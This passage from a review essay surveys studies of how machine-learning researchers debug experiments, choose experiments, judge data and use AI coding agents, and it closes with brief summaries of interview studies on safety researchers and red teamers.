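Another participant saw a related problem with handing experiments to an AI agent. If the agent tries a method from a paper and reports failure, the researcher doesn't know whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. Suppose an agent tests 100 ideas, 20 of which would improve a model. It makes a mistake in half of the experiments, and a faulty experiment never shows an improvement. Ninety ideas would appear to fail, including ten good ones, and the researcher would have to check the code for all 90 to find those ten. If the agent made a mistake in only one experiment in ten, 82 ideas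 would appear to fail, only two of them good.

In 2024, six of the eight participants doubted that AI would soon be able to do tasks like Owen's examples. One called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit for the next five years. Agents have improved much faster than that participant expected, so the interviews are a better guide to how researchers spent their time in 2024 than to how they spend it now.

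### When the question is the bug

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that every copy thought 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much thinking for research, but its computing power for experiments would grow only at the usual rate. Each researcher chose a past project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone under these conditions.

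Most of the researchers thought the time experiments take to run would become the main limit. One said it already was, because a backlog of experiments was waiting for computing power.

The interviewer then read out possible improvements, one of which was that no experiment would ever have a bug. The researchers replied that this depends on what counts as a bug. In a broad sense, a bug includes being confused about a question, running an experiment to answer it, and realising from the results that the question was misguided. One researcher thought that avoiding these subtle bugs would save significant time.

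For example, a researcher might find that a language model's long answers are wrong more often than its short ones and conclude that writing more makes the model less accurate, overlooking that it also writes more when a question is difficult. The code is correct and the scores are accurate, so testing the program would not reveal the mistake. The researcher should have given the model the same questions with different length limits.

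The five researchers' estimates show how little they agreed on the value of removing bugs or improving experiments in other ways.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments wherever possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times as fast | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times as fast | 2 to 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
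| 4 | 2 to 5 times as fast | 2 to 5 times as fast | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 5% faster | 10% to 15% faster | 15% to 20% faster |

The figures cover only the experimental part of a project. The researchers may disagree about bugs partly because they define them differently, since someone who counts misguided questions as bugs has more to gain from avoiding them than someone who counts only coding errors. The researchers said that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward, tends to have more bugs than other work. Large training runs lose little time to bugs because teams usually find them in smaller runs first.

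These are guesses about an imaginary company. Forethought found the five interviewees through its own professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviewer promised not to ask for details of their current work. This may have made them more willing to talk, but it left few concrete examples of bugs.

### How much better researchers could choose experiments

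The five also disagreed about how much anyone could gain by choosing experiments more carefully. One considered this a crucial skill but thought many people were already good at it. This researcher added that noisy results limit how good anyone can become, and that past experiments give only limited guidance on what to try next.

Random variation between training runs can be a serious obstacle. Suppose one version of a model is 0.2 percentage points more accurate than another, but retraining either version with a new random seed typically shifts its score by 0.5 points. If a researcher trains each version *n* times, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.5 × √(2/*n*). The researcher needs 50 runs of each version to reduce that to 0.1 points, half the real difference. That may be practical for a tiny model, but not for a frontier model. Even a skilled researcher who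 can run each version only once will often pick the worse one.

Another researcher thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so choosing experiments better could help a lot. For example, if five of a team's 100 experiments are worth 20 points each and the other 95 are worth one point each, the total is 195. If the team picked ten of the valuable experiments instead of five, the total would be 290, almost 50% more. If all 100 were worth about two points, choosing better would add almost nothing.

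The second researcher's argument works only if somebody can recognise the valuable experiments beforehand. This issue came up again in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mainly to get their opinions on the risks of automated AI research and on what governments and companies should do. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies and four used to.

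Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Some called the missing ability "research taste". Two thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas, and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. A PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre, a few are very valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which.

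This is useful evidence that researchers see choosing experiments as a separate skill, but it shows little about what the skill consists of. Two researchers could agree that taste matters and still choose different experiments, and Field and colleagues didn't design the interviews to collect examples of experiments that people had chosen or rejected. Neither the PhD student nor the forecaster who most clearly separated taste from carrying out experiments was on a frontier company's staff.

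### Results that change with scale

Researchers commonly try an idea on a small model before paying for a large run. At the time of Forethought's interviews, the programming time for these small experiments cost more than the computing, so faster programming would let a team run many more of them.

One interviewee warned that some methods work only at a larger scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the researcher thought it might not improve GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. A team that tried it only on GPT-2 might have dropped it.

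Suppose a new training method scores 31% on a test with a small model, while the old method scores 34%. With a model ten times as large, the new method scores 50% and the old one 49%. With a model 100 times as large, the new method scores 72% and the old one 64%. The small experiment favors the method that does worse at the largest size, and the one-point difference in the middle experiment could easily be noise. The change from three points behind to one point ahead is a better clue, but finding it takes more computing. If the researcher uses ten times as much training data for the middle model, that run takes about 100 times as much computing as the first.

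The interviewee suggested choosing the scale that gives the most information for the smallest model. Someone still has to decide which failures to retry at a larger size. One researcher imagined that AI workers would have "maybe better-calibrated intuitions" about this than people do, which suggests people were relying on intuition in 2024.

Another researcher imagined that one valuable result of having far more labour on a project would be AI workers writing a log of every experiment, including why they ran it and what they learned. The engineers Shankar and colleagues studied used tracking software that lacked these reasons.

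### Judging training data by eye

People who prepare data for language models have to make similar judgments. In *Understanding the Dataset Practitioners Behind Large Language Model Development*, Qian, Reif and Kahng (2024) studied this work at Google, their employer. They wanted to define the job and find out what tools people needed for it. After reviewing the company's teams and projects, they held 30-minute semi-structured interviews with ten people who built tools, developed models or evaluated them.

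All ten participants said data quality was a challenge and checked their data by looking through examples in a spreadsheet. One read the first ten examples and perhaps a few from the middle. Another said, "It's all my own intuition". Seven also wrote their own code to analyse data in notebooks.

Reading ten examples can reveal a fault that affects most of a dataset, but will probably miss a rare one. If 2% of the examples are faulty, ten randomly chosen examples will all look fine 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). A practitioner would need to read 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault. The first ten rows may be less informative than a random sample, since they often come from the same source.

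The practitioners used spreadsheets because spreadsheets are quick, flexible and easy to share with the directors and lawyers who had to review sensitive safety data. But several thought this was just their own habit and that colleagues probably used something more sophisticated. If everyone believes this, people have little reason to describe how they actually check data, and newcomers may assume that more careful checks exist.

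Model developers tended to leave the data to others. One assumed that the data team had fixed everything, and looked at the data only if the trained model "doesn't look right". Checking only then saves time but misses faults that don't produce surprising results, such as the forum spam that gave one of Patel's interviewees a high score. Another practitioner said that different teams added their own subsets to a dataset and that nobody was able to really review them.

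The practitioners also disagreed about what counts as good data. They could measure the accuracy of a simple classifier, but the quality of a chatbot's output is partly a matter of opinion, and so is the quality of its training examples. One said that people couldn't agree on the criteria for safety data, let alone apply them to a large dataset. This helps explain the reliance on intuition, since people have to define good data before they can check for it automatically.

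Qian and colleagues write that participants admitted to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what one already expects. The quoted comments show that participants checked by eye whether the data made sense, which makes this bias possible but doesn't prove that it occurred. To test for the bias, the researchers could have planted faults in a dataset and given half the participants a reason to expect good data.

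### What Anthropic's staff gave to Claude in 2025

By 2025, staff at frontier companies were using AI agents for a large part of this work. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, studied how AI was changing the jobs of its own engineers and researchers. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of them and interviewed 53. It also analysed 200,000 February and August transcripts from Claude Code, an agent that can edit files and run commands.

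Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude. Of those surveyed, 55% used it for debugging every day, compared with 42% for understanding existing code and 37% for adding new features. People gave Claude tasks that were boring, self-contained or easy to check, as well as simple tasks in areas they didn't know well.

One interviewee had Claude write any "throwaway" code for debugging or research, because its quality didn't matter much, but personally handled problems that were conceptually difficult or needed a very specific kind of debugging code. This distinction makes sense for software that other people will maintain. It is riskier for research, because a team may decide whether to abandon an idea based on the result of a script it runs once and deletes.

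Staff generally kept high-level planning for themselves, along with design decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the company. Some also kept small jobs because explaining them would take too long. One said they knew a lot about how their team's code worked that Claude did not, and that doing the work was quicker than writing all of this down. By August 2026, some of the Microsoft developers Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed were writing such knowledge down for their agents.

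The transcripts suggest that staff were already delegating some planning to Claude. Design and planning rose from 1.0% of Claude Code use in February to 9.9% in August, and new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. The longest series of actions Claude took without human input grew from about ten to 21 on average. These percentages don't measure how much total work people did, and an engineer who asks Claude for a plan may still make the final decision.

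Agents also made it easier to try things. On the pre-training team, which works on the first and largest stage of Claude's training, 54.6% of Claude Code use was for building new features, and much of that was running extra experiments. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to explore different approaches to a problem. Shankar and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether running many experiments was a good habit. Agents let people write experiments faster, but people still have to find enough computing power and interpret the results.

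### Checking Claude's work

More than half of the staff said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Most stayed involved and checked what Claude produced, particularly when mistakes would have serious consequences. They preferred to delegate tasks that take much less effort to check than to do. A chart or a web page often fits that description, but an experiment may not, because a wrong result can look as plausible as a right one.

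Many people trusted Claude with harder tasks as they gained experience. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and later even for their daily commute. The comparison is imperfect because drivers find out whether they have arrived, while an engineer may never learn that Claude's code contained a silent bug.

Expertise helped people notice bad suggestions. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior colleague, and said it took experience to see the problem. Some people spent more time on certain tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written.

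Several worried that they would lose the skills they needed to check Claude's work. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by letting Claude write the code. One engineer explained how this could happen in debugging. People who look for a difficult bug themselves read a lot of code unrelated to it, which teaches them how the whole system works. They learn less with Claude because it often takes them straight to the bug.

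Some engineers did tasks without Claude to stay in practice. Others weren't worried about losing skills, because they thought they could relearn them or didn't expect to need them again. Newcomers may have more to lose. A senior engineer said that junior colleagues now asked fewer questions, although they got answers faster from Claude. The advertising company in Shankar and colleagues' study trained new engineers by having them shadow an experienced colleague, and people can't learn that way from someone they rarely work with.

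The interviews show that staff worried about losing their skills, but not that they had lost them. Anthropic could test for a decline by planting faults in code written by Claude, recording who found them, and repeating the test a year later. It would also have to test whether people accept Claude's mistakes because they lack skill or have stopped checking, as the students who let ChatGPT lead their debugging may have done.

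### Perceived and measured speed

Anthropic's staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive, compared with 20% a year earlier. Anthropic describes this as more than a twofold increase, which refers to the productivity gain, not total output. By these estimates, someone who would complete 100 tasks without AI would have completed 120 with it in 2024 and 150 in 2025, an increase of 25%.

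These are self-reports from a company that sells the product. Respondents gave their names, and 68 of the 132 had answered a general invitation, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered six answers for different increases in productivity but only one for a decrease, and relied on people's memory of how productive they had been 12 months before, which may also have affected the results. Anthropic also cites a 67% rise in the number of code changes each engineer completed per day after it adopted Claude Code. This figure doesn't depend on memory, but it includes minor changes as well as important ones. Staff estimated that 27% of the work they used Claude for would not have been done without it.

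METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, ran an experiment in early 2025 comparing developers' perceived and actual speed with AI. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

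Anthropic replies that the developers in that experiment were slowed down on large projects they already knew well, the kind of work its own staff said they didn't give to Claude. That could explain a difference in speed, but not why the developers misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points. Anthropic's staff could have made the same mistake.

The 19% figure no longer describes current tools. In February, METR (2026) reported on a larger experiment that began in August 2025 with 57 developers. AI appeared to reduce task times by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had left out tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without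 AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, while the other two take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer leaves out the two long tasks, the experiment will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but can't tell by how much.

People don't always give the highest estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In another study from February, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The results suggested that the staff did these tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI. Several of the staff also made their own estimates for a few days' work, and these were all lower than the language model's.

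Even an accurate figure for such tasks would overstate the effect on a whole job. A researcher who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is 2.5 times as fast overall. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped because it wasn't worth the time.

To separate these effects, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier experiment, or they may have overcorrected. METR suggests that AI companies ask managers about their teams rather than ask people about themselves.

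These studies cover programming in general, mostly by people outside frontier companies, and none measured how quickly or reliably anyone finds a fault in a model. But they show that people can misjudge how much AI has helped them, which is a reason to treat the Anthropic figures as opinions. Anthropic has since polled its staff for the reports it publishes with new models, but METR notes that two of these polls had fewer than 20 respondents. A later poll had 130.

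### Agents at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and writing more code and running more experiments than before. OpenAI said its agents could now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, chose which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up or release a model.

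Fortune (2026) reports that the agents produced more than three days' worth of research output for every day that OpenAI's human researchers worked. As in METR's survey, some of this output may have little value. The Rundown AI adds that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but that OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the agents may not be the only cause.

Researchers were also using agents more for troubleshooting and for monitoring training runs. A second OpenAI report, published in November, estimated how often agents finished tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

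The rate was also much higher for monitoring training runs (79%) than for writing the code that runs a finished model for users (25%). The 79% figure alone doesn't show how well agents catch faults. If 80 of 100 training runs are healthy, an agent that reports every run as healthy will be right 80% of the time and miss every fault. OpenAI would need to report how many faults the agents found and how many false alarms they raised.

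Some researchers use these agents on a very large scale. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports spending on them of up to $23,000 a day for individual researchers. No one could read everything that so many agents write, so researchers have to decide which results to check. Owen's participant had asked in 2024 how to tell a bad idea from an agent's mistake, and that question comes up more often with more agents.

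Outsiders still learn about this work mainly from the companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research in July 2025 and concluded that the evidence depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. OpenAI's reports have since provided more numbers, but the company chose what to measure. An outside researcher could learn more about debugging by following a few failed experiments from start to finish and recording what the agent reported, what made someone doubt the report and how they found the cause.

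## What the studies show about unwritten experimental judgment

Patel's students had four hours to build a digit recognizer, and some of the engineers in later studies had maintained deployed models for years, but both faced several of the same decisions: when to distrust a good result, where to look when a model stops improving, which experiment to run next, when to stop, and whom to trust about a dataset. Researchers have watched people make some of these decisions, but for others they rely almost entirely on what people remember.

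### Distrusting a good result

Researchers have observed this decision more than the others, and they mostly saw people trust results they should have questioned. All ten of Patel's students accepted test scores that were too high. Most of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' 2020 study didn't question the false spike at age 38. The developers who used Balayn and colleagues' bird-recognition tool rarely looked for faults behind correct answers unless someone prompted them. In all three studies, the researchers knew what was wrong, so they could count the people who missed it.

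Interviews make practitioners' judgment look better. One of Patel's interviewees discovered that a model was detecting spam, and the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed had become almost paranoid about results that looked fine. But people can only tell an interviewer about a misleading score once they know it was misleading, so the student who estimated 98% would not have reported one.

Both descriptions may be accurate, because silent bugs had already misled the engineers several times. Knowing the subject may also help, as it may have helped the bank employees in Baghele's study.

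### Where to look when a model stops improving

Patel concluded that programmers struggled mainly because they didn't understand the process of applying machine learning, not because they didn't understand the algorithms. Several interviewees made progress only after returning to an earlier step. One interviewee's model kept confusing two related activities because the sensors couldn't pick up the difference. Tuning couldn't fix this, so the interviewee redefined the problem, merging the two activities into one category and adjusting the application.

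Practitioners disagree about which step to return to. The most experienced people who examined Balayn and colleagues' room classifier began with the network, while many production engineers and Patel's expert began with the data. Each group may have started with whatever it could check or change most easily. This is sensible if the check can also distinguish between two explanations, but retraining the model often can't do that. None of these studies shows which order finds faults fastest.

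### Choosing the next experiment

Almost all the evidence on how practitioners choose which experiments to run is self-reported, and interviewees disagree about how much skill the choice takes. Two of the managers Shankar and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether to try everything, and the researchers Forethought interviewed gave very different estimates of how much faster their work would go if they chose better.

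Researchers could measure this skill even if nobody can explain it. Suppose a researcher picks the ten most promising of a team's 40 ideas for experiments, the team then runs all 40, and ten turn out to be worthwhile. A random selection of ten would include 2.5 of the worthwhile ideas on average, and fewer than one in 100 such selections would include six or more. A researcher who picked six would therefore have shown some skill, whatever reasons they gave. The test takes a lot of compute because the team has to run the rejected ideas too, but it would be practical with small models.

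### Knowing when to stop

Researchers have seen people stop too early. The student with the 98% estimate left before time was up, and so did the people with ready-made plots in Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment. Researchers can't observe the opposite mistake, spending months on an idea that will never work, in a session of a few hours. Interviewers could ask about it, but most of the projects people described to them had eventually succeeded.

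The interviewees' rules for choosing which ideas to pursue conflict. An engineer who worked on recommendations pursued only the ideas with the largest early gains. One of the researchers Forethought interviewed warned that some methods fail on small models and work on large ones. The engineer's rule may suit a company that tests ideas on its full-sized model from the start, but a laboratory that used it while testing on a much smaller model would discard those methods.

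### Whose word to trust about a dataset

People at many companies told interviewers that they depended on colleagues to explain data, but they disagreed about how much to trust those colleagues. Data scientists at Microsoft asked engineers to justify their measurements, and one advised trusting nothing. A model developer at Google assumed the data team had already fixed any problems. The researcher with the forum posts had lost several months by trusting a colleague's features.

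Laboratory studies reveal little about this decision because the researchers supply the data. Participants in Kaur and colleagues' study had no coworker to ask about the ages. They may also have assumed that the researchers had given them sound data, which would also be a reasonable assumption at work.

### From rules to skills

Each of these decisions has a part that fits into a rule and a part that doesn't.

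| Decision | What a rule can cover | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusting a good result | Test on people the model has never seen | Whether a plausible result needs checking |
| Where to look | Draw one input as the model receives it | Which explanations are worth considering |
| Next experiment | Write down the expected result beforehand | Which ideas or features are likely to work |
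| When to stop | Set a budget or a minimum gain in advance | Whether the idea failed or the test of it did |
| Whose word to trust | Record where data came from and when units changed | Which figures ought to agree with each other |

Even the clearest rule, testing on new people, applies only to some models, and someone has to recognise when it does.

The expert who foresaw which features would work is at the other end of the range. Part of the method, plotting each feature and looking for a signal, is easy to write down, but what counts as a signal is much harder to specify. For example, in predicting which shoes customers will return, foot size and shoe size are each almost useless alone, but the difference between them is very informative. A rule that rejects every feature without a visible signal of its own would discard both. The expert could add an exception for this case, but probably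 couldn't list all the others in advance.

This sorting is based on what people have written down so far, so a judgment may look like a skill only because nobody has tried hard enough to explain it.

### Assumptions that people don't notice

For *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025), Kommiya Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners for about an hour each. They chose the 22 from 52 volunteers, mainly for their experience with machine-learning projects, and asked them what an assumption was and how they found and handled assumptions in their own work.

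Most practitioners had no set time for examining assumptions and did so only when something surprised them, an attitude one called "innocent until proven guilty". Another, a technical lead, said the team took some things for granted until a model did better than expected. They then checked whether information about the answers had leaked into the model's most important inputs.

The habit catches only errors that produce surprising results. If a team expects 85% accuracy and gets it, they have no reason to look for a leak, even if the model would score only 70% without one. The false results in the laboratory studies were about as good as participants had hoped, which may be why so many accepted them.

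Some interviewees treated assumptions as fixed starting points. One developer's most basic assumption was that numbers can represent human behaviour, because otherwise there would be no work to do. Others connected assumptions to particular data or settings, which made them easier to examine. One scientist's team assumed that empty entries in its data meant there was nothing to record. That could be wrong if, for example, a complaints column was sometimes empty because nobody was recording complaints.

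Writing an assumption down doesn't always preserve the reasoning behind it. A technical lead reduced assumptions to short, clear statements and later forgot the thinking behind them. Another practitioner replaced a model's confidence scores with "high", "medium" and "low", knowing that the difference between 0.95 and 0.97 meant little. Colleagues who see only the labels won't learn how little such differences mean. People also may not read what others have written. A lead data scientist treated the safety reports that accompany language models as mere "terms and conditions".

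Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues suggest recording each assumption next to the conclusion it supports. One of Patel's students might have written, "The test digits are new to the model, so my score shows how well it reads strangers' handwriting." Writing this out makes it easier to see that the conclusion doesn't follow, since the model had trained on other digits by the same people. The researchers didn't test whether their format helps practitioners find such gaps.

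The researchers also acknowledge that direct questions can miss unconscious assumptions, so they showed every interviewee passages from the documentation of three language models and asked for comments aloud. In one passage, the developers of Google's PaLM 2 had answered "No" when asked whether they had given priority to any group of annotators. Many interviewees readily saw that this answer involved assumptions. But they were examining someone else's answer at the interviewer's request, so the exercise doesn't show that they could find their own assumptions.

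### Recovering what papers leave out

Some knowledge missing from papers can be recovered without asking anyone. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads a machine-learning paper and tries to write code that performs as well as the original. The agent borrows from the code of related papers, runs its own program and fixes it. It then applies notes on common practice that it compiled while reproducing other papers.

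The researchers tested the agent on 40 papers about recommendations, time series and graphs. They measured the gap between the scores of the agent's code and the original code as a percentage of the higher score. If the original scores 0.80 and the agent's version scores 0.72, the gap is 10%. A program that doesn't run has a gap of 100%.

The average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for the best earlier system. The researchers also removed one part of their system at a time.

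| Version of the system | Gap, recommendations | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10.77% | 9.94% |
| Without analysing how related code could be reused | 21.77% | 25.44% |
| Without notes on common practice | 36.88% | 38.66% |
| Without selecting the most relevant papers | 44.33% | 47.66% |
| Without running and repairing the program | 49.55% | 52.33% |

Running the program made the largest difference, but much of that benefit could come from fixing crashes, which produce error messages, rather than from the agent acquiring an expert's feel for experiments. If 44% of its unrepaired programs crashed, each counting as a 100% gap, and the rest had a gap of 10%, the average gap would be 49.6%, almost exactly the figure for recommendations.

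During repairs, the agent could also see how far its results were from those in the paper, which researchers can't do with a new idea. Patel's students had no published result to compare with their 98%, which was wrong. The agent might have reached the right score with different settings from the original's, although experts who compared its code with the papers rated the code 8.49 out of 10, against 6.23 for the earlier system. The experiment shows that an agent can often work out how to reach a known answer, but it doesn't test whether the agent would distrust a false one or choose a worthwhile experiment.

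Li and colleagues take their categories of tacit knowledge from Collins but change their meanings. They use his category of bodily skill for decisions that become clear when a program runs, such as how to arrange an array or schedule the training. An engineer could usually explain these decisions in a sentence. They also define tacit knowledge as whatever their agent can recover with all its resources but not from the paper alone, which excludes anything the agent can't recover.

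The notes on common practice are the best evidence that at least some unwritten skill can be turned into written advice. The agent reproduced groups of papers that used similar methods, and kept a practice only if it recurred in about half of the papers in a group and improved results on other papers. The early notes covered simple engineering rules, and later ones included training tricks and design advice. Other language models also did better with the notes. Researchers in these fields evidently share habits that their papers don't spell out.

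### What experts write when they try

Godbole, Dahl and colleagues (2023) tried to write down how to get good results from neural networks in Google Research's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*. They complain that people rarely document the recipes they actually use. Researchers leave the process out of their papers to tell a cleaner story, and engineers in companies seldom have time to generalise from their work.

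The chapter *A scientific approach to improving model performance* turns a lot of judgment into instructions. Before each round of experiments, the reader sorts the hyperparameters into three groups. "Scientific" hyperparameters are the ones whose effect the reader wants to measure. "Nuisance" hyperparameters must be tuned separately for each value of the scientific ones to make the comparison fair. "Fixed" hyperparameters stay the same throughout, so the conclusion may hold only for those values.

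If an engineer wants to know whether a network should have five layers or six, the number of layers is the scientific hyperparameter and the learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter.

| Learning rate | Error with five layers | Error with six layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 9% |
| 0.003 | 9% | 7% |

An engineer who tries only a learning rate of 0.01 will choose five layers. When each network is trained at its better learning rate, the six-layer network does better by 7% to 8%. A beginner can follow this procedure without any intuition about networks.

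Other instructions are just as definite. One is to widen the range of settings if the best result lies at its edge. Another is to look at the training curves of at least the best few runs, because rising training error usually means a bug. A third is to consider repeating the best run with different random seeds before adopting a change, to see how much the score varies by chance.

The chapter also proposes combining manual and automatic tuning to resolve the argument over which to use. Google recommends running an automatic search in every round, while a person chooses the search range, studies the plots and decides which question to test next. It advises spending most of the time learning how the model responds, and only a little on getting the best score. Many of the people Hasebrook and colleagues interviewed tuned by hand because they also wanted to understand their model.

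The instructions become vaguer about when to stop. The chapter says it is very hard to know whether a search has tried enough settings. It advises readers to run as many as their resources allow and to calibrate their "intuitive confidence" by looking at plots repeatedly. It says that dividing a budget among the aims of a search takes "some level of domain knowledge". It also advises adopting an improvement only if it outweighs the complexity it adds, but gives no measure for comparing the two.

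The playbook also begins after much of the hardest work is over, because it assumes the reader already has a training program that runs and gives reasonable results. An engineer whose network receives scrambled photographs wouldn't meet that condition, and might not know it. The playbook therefore partly supports the sorting. Experts can write good rules for a fair comparison, but they rely on experience or cost when deciding how much searching is enough. The playbook's advice also rests on its authors' experience, and the chapter doesn't compare people who follow it with people who don't.

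### Experts and novices on the same task

Few of these studies compare how well experts and novices do the same task, or test whether the habits people recommend improve their results.

In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared people directly by having 31 participants tune the same image-recognition network for up to two hours. Participants could change 15 hyperparameters, 11 of which already had common default values. The researchers then trained the network ten times with each person's final settings and tested it on 500 held-out photographs.

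People with more months of experience got more accurate models (Spearman's correlation 0.60, *p* < .001) and needed fewer attempts to reach a given accuracy. These results are better evidence of skill than people's recollections, because everyone had the same network, data and hardware. Novices more often said they were guessing.

Starting with the default settings may explain part of the difference. Most of the experienced people left the 11 optional settings at their defaults at first, while novices tended to change them straight away. Everyone who started with the defaults ended above 50% accuracy. This advice is easy to write down, so a follow-up study could give it to half of a group of novices and measure how much of the gap disappears.

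The study has other limits. The "experts" had as little as nine months' experience, and all the participants worked on one small problem. The researchers compared the groups using Levene's test, which checks whether results are equally spread out, not whether one group did better on average. Participants tried about 15 combinations each, but Anand and colleagues don't report how well a computer would do by trying 15 random combinations and keeping the best. Without that comparison, the study shows that experienced people did better than novices, but not whether they did better than random search.

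Months of experience may also be a poor measure of skill, since experienced people in Balayn and colleagues' bird study differed widely in how many faults they found.

Defenders of interviews can reply that interviewers want to find out what can happen and how people think about it, not to measure effects. For that they need informative people more than a representative sample, which is how Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues defend their choice of participants. One good account is enough to show that a model can learn to detect spam instead of an event. Researchers also need to know about a kind of fault before they can design an experiment on it, and Humbatova and colleagues' interviews revealed whole kinds of fault that were missing from the public records.

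This is a good defence of interviews, but it doesn't support claims about which habits work. Shankar and colleagues, for example, describe what successful teams aim for but don't compare them with unsuccessful teams. Interviewers also need to separate what people did from what they say they would do. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, a review of 184 papers on visual tools. They couldn't observe people's knowledge directly, so they inferred it partly from actions such as editing data or changing settings. They recorded whether each paper reported an action someone had taken or only one the tool might allow.

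Interviews and experiments work best in sequence. Kaur and colleagues planted errors that they had learned about in interviews, and Saeb and colleagues measured a kind of error that one of Patel's interviewees had described years earlier. None of these researchers has tested log-keeping in this way.

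## What these studies miss about frontier safety work

Most of the practitioners in these studies wanted a model to perform a task well, such as reading digits or detecting fraud. Frontier safety researchers test, explain or correct the behaviour of the most capable AI models to prevent harm. They also train models and run experiments, but few published studies look at how these researchers work, and the closest ones mostly had other aims.

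### Interviews with safety researchers and red teamers

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked why the field does so little research with human participants and did not set out to study how researchers debug experiments. They recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI. Only 32 of the 93 survey respondents and six of the 17 interviewees did mainly technical work, and one interviewee worked in industry. Bo and colleagues note that people who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in such research.

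Some of the interviewees still explained choices that would never appear in a paper. One said a colleague who ran large studies with people wanted to go back to benchmarks (standard tests for models), because a benchmark takes a few months "and then it's done." The same interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another had lost the funding for a study that would have cost about $300,000. A theoretical researcher avoided studies with people because she thought colleagues would take her, as a woman, less seriously for running them.

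Two other studies are about red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour so that developers can find its weaknesses. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who created or reused collections of prompts designed to make language models fail. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Depending on their training, interviewees treated red teaming as open-ended exploration or as a classification task. They wrote prompts from scratch, adapted existing collections or drew on people's conversations with models.

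*Organization Matters* (2025) is based on interviews with 17 red teamers at companies and universities. It is mainly about how organisations affect red teaming, although the interviewers also asked people to explain their testing strategies. At least five of the 17 were university researchers in their twenties, whose work may differ a good deal from that of a safety team at a frontier company.

These two studies come closest to the subject, since red teamers have to decide what to try next and when a failure matters. But both rely on self-reports. Nobody has yet given a group of red teamers the same model and recorded what each one tried, as Patel did with ten people for digit recognition.

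### The culture of the field

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies the community around this research through its career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Someone reading a forum can see which ideas catch on and whose opinion counts, but not why a researcher discarded a set of results.

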